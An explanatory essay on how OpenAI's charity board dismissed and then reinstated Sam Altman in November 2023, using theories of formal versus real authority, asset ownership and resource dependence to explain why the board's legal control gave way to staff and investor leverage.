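# Formal control versus practical leverage in nonprofit-owned AI labs

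## OpenAI's legal structure in 2023 and the five days in November

At OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, a body with a legal duty to a public mission has formal control over the commercial business, meaning the right to make decisions such as appointing directors or dismissing the chief executive. Practical leverage is the ability to change what happens by giving or withholding what others need, such as labour, money, computing or approval. A board can have a great deal of formal control and very little leverage. The best-documented case is OpenAI in November 2023, when the directors of the charity that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days they had agreed to take him back, and all but one of them had agreed to leave.

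### The charity and the companies beneath it

OpenAI began in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a tax-exempt Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its board came to think that gifts and grants would never pay for the research, so in 2019 the charity created a business beneath itself that could take investors' money. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, explain how the charity kept control of that business. It owned OpenAI GP LLC, the general partner (the partner with the power to manage) of a partnership in which employees and outside investors held their stakes. OpenAI GP LLC also managed a further subsidiary, in which the partnership held a majority stake and Microsoft a minority stake. The charity's board therefore directed every layer, however little of the money had come from the charity. This structure was still in place in September 2025, when TechRepublic's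 *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* described it, and OpenAI replaced it the following month.

Investors signed a partnership agreement that put the charity's board in charge and bound the business to the charity's purposes. The subsidiary's operating agreement advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". They also accepted a cap on their returns, with anything above it due to the charity, which is why OpenAI called the business a capped-profit company. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* gives Microsoft's cap as 100 times its initial investment of $1 billion. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, doubted that the cap would ever limit the company's returns. In a July 2019 email that GeekWire, a technology news site, found among court exhibits, Hood wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies"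 and that the real money for Microsoft would come from selling OpenAI cloud computing.

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by November 2023 but had no board seat and no vote on who ran the company. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, found that venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global were in the same position. OpenAI's investors could not vote out directors whose decisions they disliked, as shareholders in an ordinary company can.

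Microsoft could veto some decisions. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire also read, lists "Major Decisions" that needed the consent of the investing partners: changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Partners' votes were weighted by how much they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total. The choice of chief executive is not among the examples GeekWire gives, and the board made that choice without consulting Microsoft.

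### Six directors, four votes

By the autumn of 2023 the charity's board had shrunk to six people, listed in the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The three outsiders, who held no equity in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

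Almost every board decision needed only a majority, so any four of the six directors could act. The bylaws dated from January 2016 and, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, let a majority add or remove directors. WIRED's *How OpenAI's Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power* (2023) adds that the majority could remove any director, including the chair, at any time, with or without cause and without notice. Four directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive, remove him and the chair from the board, and name a successor by signing a document, without telling the other two beforehand or getting anyone's permission. They could not merge or restructure the company by themselves, since those were Major Decisions.

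The directors also had a duty to use these powers for the charity. Aprill and colleagues argue that if the directors had come to doubt that they could supervise Altman, and so judge whether he was advancing the charity's purposes, they were fulfilling their legal duty by removing him. This argument does not settle whether the decision was wise or well prepared.

### 16 to 22 November 2023

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* (2025), he says he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that a series of departures made this happen. Toner testified at trial that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the decision (Fortune, 2026). The three outside directors asked Sutskever for supporting material, and he sent them, but no one else on the board, a 52-page memo accusing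 Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document ending Altman's employment and naming Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They told Murati that night, which gave her less than a day to prepare. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, The Verge, 2026) describes the document from the trial evidence.

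At noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November, the board told Altman he was fired and immediately announced it publicly. The announcement (OpenAI, 2023) gave a single reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It added that Brockman would step down as chair but stay at the company, reporting to the new chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a handful of other researchers. Many more employees told Altman and Brockman that they would follow.

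Talks about Altman's return began over the weekend. On Saturday 18 November, Microsoft's lawyers drew up papers for a subsidiary that could employ him. Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday the directors also spoke with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival lab, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. He was "very unhappy about it" but said the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The merger talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Under the 2019 memo, a merger would also have needed Microsoft's consent.

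The first round of negotiations failed on Sunday 19 November. D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree on a new board, and Altman texted Murati that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo that the proposed line-up "doesn't work". Murati, still interim chief executive, had by then rehired Altman, and she texted him that D'Angelo knew. The board instead issued a statement standing by the dismissal and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of the team.

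By Monday 20 November, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees were signing a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal four days earlier, also signed. Early that morning Murati had texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign".

The settlement took another day and a half. On Tuesday 21 November, Shear was talking to the remaining directors while Altman discussed possible new directors by text with Nadella and other Microsoft executives. According to The Day, OpenAI announced a deal at about 10 p.m. Pacific time, which was already Wednesday 22 November on the east coast, so both dates appear in accounts of the settlement. Shear had held the job for about two days. Fortune (2023) quotes him as "deeply pleased" with the result.

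### What each side got

Altman got his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him resigned. Under the agreement in principle reported in Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023), Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board and Brockman would return to the company. The new board would consist of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. The employees who had signed the letter therefore got most of what they had asked for.

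The outgoing directors obtained less. OpenAI committed to an independent investigation of Altman's conduct and the events that led to his dismissal, and D'Angelo kept his seat; Axios' *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat* (2023) describes both as gains for the old board. Two other terms, which 9to5Mac counted among the compromises, also partly suited them. Neither Altman nor Brockman would sit on the initial board, and the corporate structure would not change. The charity therefore kept every legal power it had held on 16 November, although different people now exercised those powers.

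Microsoft initially had no place on the three-member board. It had learned of Sam Altman's firing by phone only minutes beforehand. By the end of November it had a non-voting seat, which let it attend board meetings and hear of similar decisions earlier.

The concessions to the old board did not last long. Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers conducted dozens of interviews. In March 2024 Taylor announced that the board had "unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI" (Fortune, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, 2024). Altman also rejoined the board, less than four months after giving up his seat. The board did not release a written report of the lawyers' findings.

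### The evidence and its limits

Reporters in 2023 worked fast and often relied on unnamed people close to one side. Their accounts agree on the main events but differ on details. Confino, relying on Axios, wrote that Nadella learned of the dismissal a minute before it became public, but according to the filings that GeekWire read, Murati called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board spoke to Altman. Counts of the letter's signatures range from more than 700 to more than 750, probably because people were still signing.

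Some participants then gave interviews. Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the aim had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", and accused the company of trying to intimidate her into restoring Altman (Fortune, 2023). The longest later account is a New Yorker investigation of about 16,000 words by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026. The reporters discuss it in the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026).

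Most of what has been learned since then comes from a lawsuit Elon Musk filed in 2024. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had given it $38 million, claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he funded and enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. Altman's dismissal became part of the case because Musk argued that the board had caught Altman in the same kind of deception. The two sides' lawyers obtained internal messages and questioned nearly everyone involved under oath.

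In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the main claims go to trial, including the claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of charitable trust, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes her finding "considerable evidence raising a triable issue of fact" about what Microsoft knew. This meant the question could go to a jury, but the jury never answered it. After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. The claim against Microsoft was also dismissed, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon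 Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

So no court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed the charity or whether Microsoft had a part in it, and the verdict doesn't show which side's account is right. No claim in the case concerned whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

The documents and testimony are still valuable, but they should be read with some care because each side chose what to present. GeekWire, which worked from more than 200 documents, describes the exhibits in Musk's filings as a partial record, selected to support his claims. On the defence side, for instance, Sutskever called the board's process "rushed" in answer to OpenAI's lawyer, who also asked how often Toner and McCauley had attended in person.

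Text messages are the best of this material for establishing who did what and in what order, though their exact timing can be uncertain. Field dates one text, in which Murati describes Shear's appointment as still to come, to about 2:30 on Monday morning, but GeekWire reports that Shear was in post by Sunday. The exhibits may use different time zones. Messages from that weekend can also be second-hand. On Sunday, Scott emailed colleagues "our best understanding of what was going on", pointing to friction between Sutskever and Altman, but Scott had not been part of the board's discussions and was helping a colleague put together a timeline. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the opening of the email.

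The participants' motives are harder to establish. Sutskever gave his deposition in October 2025, nearly two years after the events, and often could not remember. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Much of his memo relied on what Murati had told him, and he had not checked it with the other people it named. Brockman testified while holding a stake of about $30 billion. Musk owned a competing AI company, and Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had led to the loss of their board seats. None of this means that any of them were untruthful, but there is little evidence against which to check their later explanations of why they acted as they did. For the board's decision to resign and bring Altman back, even a later explanation is missing. Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever about it,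 but the partial transcript in circulation contains no answer.

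## Why a legal right to decide may not settle what happens

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman and used it, but within five days they agreed to reinstate him. Economists and sociologists had already spent decades studying why people with the right to decide don't always get the outcome they chose, mostly with ordinary companies in mind. Some explain it by what those people know, others by what they own or whom they depend on.

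### Knowing enough to decide

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Someone who has the right to decide but knows little about the choices will usually approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate real authority. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

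Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, such as a board and its managers. They can carry out one project or none. All the projects look alike at the start, and at least one would be very bad for each side, so neither wants to pick at random. The board has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the managers have probability e. Each side chooses how much effort to put into finding out and, all else equal, prefers less effort.

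If the board has learned the facts, it chooses the option it prefers. Otherwise, it approves the managers' proposal, provided the managers have learned enough to make one. The managers' proposal therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the board learns the facts and e is the probability that the managers learn enough to make a proposal.

How much this matters to the board depends on how far the two sides want the same things. Let B be the board's gain from its favourite project and b the managers' gain from theirs. If the managers' favourite goes ahead, the board can expect only a fraction α of B. If the board's favourite goes ahead, the managers can expect a fraction β of b. Aghion and Tirole call α and β congruence parameters. Both are above 0 and can be at most 1, which means full agreement. The payoffs are:

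Board: EB + (1 − E)eαB − the board's cost of finding out

Managers: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − the managers' cost of finding out

Suppose the board has a one in ten chance of learning the facts (E = 0.1) and the managers have a nine in ten chance (e = 0.9). The board keeps every legal right, but its own choice goes ahead only 10% of the time. The managers' choice goes ahead 81% of the time, and nothing happens in the other 9%. If the managers largely share the board's aims (α = 0.9), the board's expected gain before costs is about 0.83B. If they don't (α = 0.2), it falls to about 0.26B. An oversight board has a legal duty to a mission, not to investors' returns. It exists because people expect the mission and the profits to conflict at some point, so it has to worry most about low values of α.

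Such a board could try to learn more, but if it then overrules the managers more often, they gain less from finding good projects and search less. Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that give managers more real authority even when the board keeps the right to decide, including a board with too much to supervise or too little time to investigate. When there are several principals, each may leave the checking to the others. OpenAI's three outside directors had other work, so a low E is plausible, though nobody has measured it. Managers can also choose what to tell the board, which other models treat in detail.

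The model can't explain what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, because it assumes that an informed board always gets its way. Four OpenAI directors thought they knew enough to overrule management, but they still did not get their way. Aghion and Tirole left quitting out of their basic model because no decision in it leaves the subordinate worse off than doing nothing. They note that the model would naturally include quitting if the boss's choice could badly hurt the subordinate. They also quote Herbert Simon's older definition of authority, in which a subordinate accepts a boss's decisions only within an "area of acceptance". Altman's dismissal evidently fell outside that area for most of OpenAI's staff.

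In one extension of Aghion and Tirole's model, which comes closer to the OpenAI case, managers may start projects without approval. The board can stop a project later but takes a loss by doing so, so it steps in only when the harm from the project exceeds that loss. Aghion and Tirole compare this to impeaching a president. The loss is known in advance in their model, whereas at OpenAI the staff and Microsoft could increase it after the board had acted.

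### Owning what people need for their work

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, assume that an owner's only right over an asset is to exclude others from it. This right gives the owner indirect power over people. Workers who need a machine to be productive will act partly in its owner's interest, because they will have to bargain with the owner over access later. Hart and Moore separate control of an asset from a claim on its profits. OpenAI's 2019 structure also separated the two, giving control to the charity and capped claims on profits to investors and staff.

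Hart and Moore's main example is a luxury yacht. The chef can learn a cuisine for which a rich customer would pay 240, at a cost of 100. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef later has to split the 240 three ways, with the skipper and the customer, and gets 80. So the chef doesn't learn it. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and has no part in the bargaining, so the chef gets 120, which is more than the cost of learning. Ownership changes what the chef does without anyone giving an order. But Hart and Moore assume that no other yachts are nearby. A chef who could cook the same food on another yacht would care much less about who owned this one.

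A charity's influence over people may depend on what it can exclude them from. *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* (1991) assumes that nobody can buy or sell human capital, so one person influences another by controlling physical capital. Hart and Moore suspect that their argument also covers intangible assets such as goodwill, but they insist that there must be some nonhuman asset. Without one, they ask, "Authority over what? Control over what?"

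If an AI lab's staff leave, the lab loses their skills, and the chips it uses usually belong to a cloud company. A charity that controls the lab would normally hold the remaining assets through its subsidiaries: the model weights (the numbers that training produces, which make up the finished model), code, patents and brand.

The model weights probably give the charity the most power, since a team that leaves without them has to train a new model, which takes money, time and many chips. Code is easier to replace, because the people who wrote it can write something similar. Patents are also a weak barrier. Rajan and Zingales (2001), in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, note that former employees are well placed to get around them, and cite a finding that 71% of the companies on a list of fast-growing American firms had founders who exploited an opportunity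 created by their previous employer. A brand helps retain customers more than researchers. Denying departing staff access to these assets achieves less if the charity has already licensed any of them to a partner willing to hire those staff.

Weights are also useless without chips to run them on. Hart and Moore conclude that two assets which are worthless apart should have one owner, using the example of a yacht whose galley belongs to the chef and whose hull belongs to the skipper. A charity that controls the weights but rents the chips has the split ownership they advise against, because it needs a supplier's agreement before it can use its main asset.

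Hart and Moore also explain that an employer can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, while a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. OpenAI's board tried to dismiss only Altman. Once nearly all the employees had threatened to follow him, the board had to choose, as a customer would, between keeping everyone, including Altman, and losing almost everyone.

A right to exclude is mostly a right to stop things, so a charity may be able to keep a model off the market but can't make anyone train the next one. Its formal control should therefore be most effective when it orders a halt, and least effective when an order requires months of willing work under a new chief executive. Even a halt depends on employees, who run the servers and hold the passwords. Holmström (1999), in *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, objects that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own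 assets but not why firms do. The objection also applies to a charity, since its directors don't personally own its assets and need staff to exclude people on their behalf.

### Controlling access

Rajan and Zingales (1998), in *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, propose that deciding who gets access to a critical resource may work better than ownership as a source of power. Zingales (2000), in *In Search of New Foundations*, attributes the difference to timing. An owner can take an asset away after people have built their skills around it, while whoever controls access decides beforehand who gets to build those skills. The resource can be a person's talent or a set of client relationships, which no court can transfer to a legal owner.

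Their standard case is the British advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi. In 1994 its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, proposed a generous package of share options for himself after several years of poor returns. American fund managers with 30% of the shares were furious, and the shareholders voted the proposal down. Saatchi left, several senior executives resigned soon afterwards, and together they started a rival agency that quickly took some of the firm's most important accounts. The shareholders had the legal right to reject the proposal, but they lost much of the firm as a result. Clients and colleagues followed Saatchi because they had become used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him.

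Rajan and Zingales think the directors should have started gathering power much earlier, by deciding for themselves who reported to whom and who dealt with which clients. Most boards leave these decisions to management, which in their view gives away the power a board needs to protect its interests. They don't conclude that the shareholders should have paid up. Rajan (2012), in *The Corporation in Finance*, similarly argues that outside financiers gain control once the people in a firm, including its founder, have become replaceable. Altman was not replaceable in that sense in November 2023, when OpenAI's board went through two successors in five days.

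The Saatchi case fits an AI lab imperfectly. Rajan and Zingales were writing about a world in which finance had become easy to get and equipment easy to copy, so a team could leave and buy what it needed. An advertising team needs little equipment, but researchers who want to train a leading model need huge amounts of compute (chips and data centres), which few companies can provide. This should make them easier to keep than advertising executives, unless one of those companies offers to hire them, as Microsoft did.

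### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treated power as a property of a relationship, so calling someone powerful means little until you say over whom. On this view, the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A, or Pab = Dba. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A can provide, and falls as it gets easier for B to find it elsewhere. Emerson's example is employees with other job openings, who depend less on their present employer. Economists use the term "outside option" for what a party gets if it walks away.

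OpenAI's board and staff depended on each other, so each had power over the other. A single researcher had little power because the company could carry on without them. Emerson describes four ways for the weaker side to reduce the imbalance. It can care less about what the stronger side offers, find it elsewhere, make the stronger side value the relationship more, or cut off the stronger side's alternatives, typically by forming a coalition. The employees who signed the letter formed such a coalition, which took away the board's option of running the company with whoever remained. They also had an alternative to OpenAI because Microsoft had offered them jobs. This doesn't explain how hundreds of people coordinated to sign.

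Emerson also defines power as a potential, which shows only when one side demands something the other resists, so an untested board's power is hard to assess. Its control can look complete for years because it has never asked for anything staff or investors seriously objected to.

In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) extended the idea from individuals to organisations, in what scholars now call resource dependence theory. A summary of the book on AcaWiki, a wiki of academic work, lists the factors that determine how dependent one organisation is on another: how important the resource is, how concentrated control of it is, and how much discretion the holder has over who gets it. Computing is important to an AI lab, and few suppliers can provide it on the scale a leading lab needs. A supplier's discretion depends on its contracts.

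An organisation can manage its dependence on a supplier in several ways, which Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, rank from least to most constraining: keeping alternative suppliers, forming alliances and joint ventures, giving the supplier a board seat, and merging. They describe the board seat as "trading sovereignty for support". OpenAI made a version of this trade in late November 2023 but gave up little sovereignty, because Microsoft's board seat carried no vote.

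The evidence for resource dependence theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Davis and Cobb point out that much of the original data compared whole industries, and patterns across industries may not hold for individual firms. Wry et al. (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, discuss the complaint that the theory has become little more than an appealing metaphor. Emerson left open how a party's desire for something and its ability to get it elsewhere combine to produce dependence. These ideas help identify who could obstruct a board, but they don't predict who will win a dispute.

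### Four questions to ask of any board order

Together, the theories suggest four questions about any order from an oversight board. An order that fails on one of them may not hold, even if the board clearly has the right to give it.

| Question | Why the legal right may not be enough | Altman's dismissal in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the people who receive the order carry it out? | They may know more than the board does, or refuse | At first; by Sunday the interim chief executive was planning to rehire him |
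| Do the people stay? | Nobody can own their skill | A few resigned at once, and nearly all the rest threatened to |
| Do suppliers and funders continue? | The board may have no substitute for them | Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and key staff |
| Does the board survive to enforce it? | Directors can give way even if no outsider can remove them | Three of the four who signed the order agreed to leave |

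The theories mostly assume that whoever holds the right to decide will keep it, so they leave out the question of whether the board will survive. OpenAI's directors resigned under pressure, and their successors were free to reverse anything they had decided.

A threat to leave can be enough to defeat an order. Most of the people who signed the letter never left, and Microsoft never had to employ them. The answers also depend on the order. Delaying one product might annoy the staff without making many of them leave, and it wouldn't require a new leader. A foolish order could pass on all four counts, because the test doesn't measure whether an order is wise.

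Directors of a charity, unlike those of an ordinary company, can respond to pressure by accepting the loss of the business. In the podcast episode *Profit or Purpose?* (Capitalisn't, 2025), Rose Chan Loui, one of the three lawyers behind *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, recalls Toner saying that shutting OpenAI down could be the right thing to do, given its purpose. In Emerson's terms, a board that is prepared to see the company fail depends less on the people who keep it going. But this willingness is only useful if closing the company would stop the work. If those people carry on the same work at Microsoft, the charity loses both its company and its say over the work.

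### The case that the structure worked

Benjamin Leff, a scholar of nonprofit law, calls the board's authority to remove Altman "over Microsoft's obvious objection" the clearest evidence that OpenAI's arrangements were legally proper. A charity that runs a business jointly with investors can lose its tax exemption if the business benefits the investors too much. After a wave of hospital mergers in the 1990s, the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, settled on a test that presumes the business serves charitable purposes if the charity has enough control over it.

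Leff's point holds even though Microsoft had little chance to object in advance. The board removed the chief executive against the wishes of its largest investor, which could not legally stop it. Directors who owed their seats to investors would have found it much harder to remove him.

Leff is less sure how to interpret the quick reversal that followed. It might mean that the control test puts too much weight on who sits on the board and too little on who has power in the relationship, or that the directors changed their minds about what was best for OpenAI. The second reading is hard to rule out because there is little evidence of why they gave way, but it would be easier to believe if they had reinstated Altman and kept their seats.

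*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, blames the design of the governance structure. OpenAI and Anthropic restrained their shareholders, on the theory that shareholders threatened the mission, but gave a share of future profits to people and companies they could not do without, such as scarce researchers and big technology firms. The chapter calls these "superstakeholders". At OpenAI, the employees had moved from the charity to a commercial subsidiary, where they received equity. The structure may therefore have worked as its lawyers intended and still not restrained the parties best placed to defeat it.

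The board did remove Altman and won an investigation in the settlement, so Bethany McLean, a co-host of Capitalisn't, goes too far when she says the episode showed it to be "toothless". But Leff defends only the board's power to give the order. Leff expected OpenAI to keep passing the control test under its new directors because most of them would still be financially independent. By that measure, the charity had as much control after the settlement as before.

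## How the staff's threat to leave worked

OpenAI's employees had no vote on who sat on the board. Their leverage came from the letter that nearly all of them signed.

### The letter and its signatures

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* prints the staff's letter in full. The signatories wanted every current director to resign, Altman and Brockman to return, and the board to appoint two new lead independent directors. They suggested people such as Bret Taylor, who joined the board, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had left it earlier that year and did not return.

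The employees' letter was less firm about resignation than most headlines suggested. They wrote that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. They said they would "take this step imminently, unless" the board met their demands. The letter set no date, and signing it did not commit anyone to leave.

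Most of the letter is about the directors' conduct. The employees complained that the board had given no written evidence for its allegations, had negotiated in bad faith and had replaced Murati after two days. They also objected to the directors telling executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever later testified that Toner had used roughly those words when executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away.

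Neowin reported nearly 500 signatures early on Monday 20 November. The Decoder (2023), citing posts by two staff members, reported that about 650 of 770 employees had signed, then 730. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 had signed (97%), according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

Besides Murati, the signatories included Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and John Schulman, a co-founder. Sutskever also signed, even though he was still a director and so was demanding his own resignation. The Irish Times reports that staff had pressed him over the weekend to change sides, and he publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. He has since testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about it either way.

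### Why people signed

Loyalty to Altman was one reason employees signed the letter. On Saturday night, most of them, including Murati, had publicly declared their support for him. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* called it "the night of a hundred hearts". But people could be angry about the process without being loyal to him. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that by Monday morning he thought the board should probably resign because it had lost the staff's trust. He still refused to sign the letter, partly because he thought it should have called for an independent board.

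Others feared that OpenAI would collapse. More than 100 customers had asked Anthropic about switching, according to a report cited by The Decoder. An investor told the Financial Times that rivals were "crawling all over" OpenAI's staff. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, offered to match the salary of any OpenAI researcher who sent him a CV.

Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified in May 2026 that she signed the letter only because she expected that, without Altman, OpenAI's employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* quotes her as believing that Altman's return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate". Campbell was a witness for Musk, speaking two and a half years later about a letter that had become awkward for people worried about safety, so she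 had some reason to distance herself from it. Her explanation is still plausible, because the signatories were threatening to move to Microsoft, which is what she wanted to prevent.

The 747 signatures don't measure support for Altman. Campbell signed for another reason, and Aschenbrenner did not sign, although he agreed with the demand that the directors resign.

Social pressure is harder to assess. Aschenbrenner says that he declined to sign "despite pressure to do so", and that Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike were probably the most senior people who didn't sign. Only 23 names were missing by Monday night, so anyone who held out would be easy to identify if Altman came back. All three men left within months. OpenAI told employees that it had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking, which he disputes, and he says that a company lawyer had asked him what he was doing during the board crisis. In *OpenAI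 #8*, the blogger thezvi suspects that his refusal to sign counted against him. The other two may have left for unrelated reasons. To judge the pressure to sign, what employees feared that Monday matters more than what happened to them later, and Aschenbrenner's is the only account of those fears.

### What staff stood to lose

OpenAI gave employees profit participation units, or PPUs, as well as salaries. A PPU is a claim on a share of the company's future profits, without a vote. OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, so staff depended on tender offers, which are arranged sales to investors, to turn their PPUs into cash.

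One of these sales was nearly complete when the board dismissed Altman. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading a group of buyers at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The Information reported that the sale would cover up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more. Spread evenly over 770 people, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each. The real sums must have varied widely, because holdings were unequal and former employees and other investors could sell too.

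By Saturday 18 November the sale was in doubt. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that three former employees who had planned to take part now expected either no sale or a lower price. The buyers had not yet wired the money, and Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. When he did, The Information reported that the sale was going ahead again.

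Fortune (2024) pointed out that staff would also have lost out by going to Microsoft. It reported that Microsoft had offered to match their pay, but a salary doesn't replace a stake in a company whose value is rising quickly. SemiAnalysis speculated that Microsoft would give them its own shares in place of their PPUs. Without an exchange like that, employees could expect to keep their stakes at anything like the Thrive price only if Altman returned. They therefore had a strong financial reason to sign the letter, but only a weak one to actually leave.

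It is unclear how much employees' equity influenced their threat to leave. Sutskever testified that he was not concerned about losing his equity that weekend, though his lawyer would not let him say what it was worth. Employees who cared mainly about the share sale had little reason to mention it in a letter about the mission.

### When one person's best choice is to leave

Presumably, few employees wanted to leave OpenAI for its own sake. Whether leaving made sense for each of them depended on how many others they expected to leave, which economists call a coordination problem. A lab that has lost most of its researchers is a much worse place to work. Karen Brenner of New York University's Stern School of Business told Confino that if the talent pool walks out, "it calls the whole enterprise into question".

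A small model shows how it works. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a job at a fully staffed OpenAI is worth 100 to each employee, and that this value falls in proportion to departures. If a share s of colleagues leave, staying is worth 100(1 − s). Someone who resigns without another job arranged expects to end up with something worth 30, after allowing for the search and the risk. That person should leave only if

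30 > 100(1 − s), which means s > 0.7.

So the tipping point is 70%. If another company guarantees everyone a job worth 60, the tipping point drops to 40%. For a job worth w, it is 1 − w/100.

| Share of colleagues expected to leave | Value of staying | Best choice with no job arranged (worth 30) | Best choice with a guaranteed job (worth 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | Stay | Stay |
| 30% | 70 | Stay | Stay |
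| 50% | 50 | Stay | Leave |
| 80% | 20 | Leave | Leave |

The guaranteed job is much worse than the old one (60 versus 100), so nobody would take it if everyone else stayed. It matters only because it is better than staying at a half-empty company.

Expectations in this model tend to be self-fulfilling. Few people leave if everyone expects few departures, but everyone leaves if they all expect departures above the tipping point, even though they would all have preferred that everyone stay. The employees needed to know what their colleagues were likely to do. A public list of names with a rising count showed them this more precisely than the declarations of support on Saturday night had.

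Employees knew that some signatories would never leave. Suppose each employee guessed that half would follow through. With 97% signing, the expected share of departures is about 48%. That is too low to make leaving worthwhile for someone with no job arranged, so everyone would know the threat was empty. It is high enough for someone with a guaranteed job, which makes the threat believable. A job offer can therefore make the letter more powerful even if hardly anyone accepts it.

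Signing also had a tipping point, probably a much lower one. The first few dozen people to sign such a letter take a risk, because management can single them out if the letter fails. At OpenAI, Murati signed first and other executives joined her, so much of the management that might have punished signatories had also signed. As more employees signed, signing became safer and refusing became more conspicuous.

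The model treats all employees as identical, but they weren't. A well-known researcher with several offers might value leaving at 80 and go once they expected 20% of their colleagues to leave. Someone whose visa depended on the job might wait until almost everybody had gone. These differences can make a walkout easier to start, since the people with the best alternatives leave early and each departure makes staying less attractive for the rest. They can also stop it partway if too few employees fall between these extremes.

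It also leaves out the outcome most signatories hoped for, in which the board gave in and nobody had to leave. Reinstatement would restore the old job, worth 100, and revive the share sale. For an employee who wanted that outcome, signing had little downside and made it more likely.

### How many would have gone

Nobody knows how many of the 747 signatories would have left. Only a few people had resigned by the time the letter appeared, and the settlement came before the rest had to choose. The Irish Times cites a person with direct knowledge of the talks who said the board was ready to test the staff's willingness to quit.

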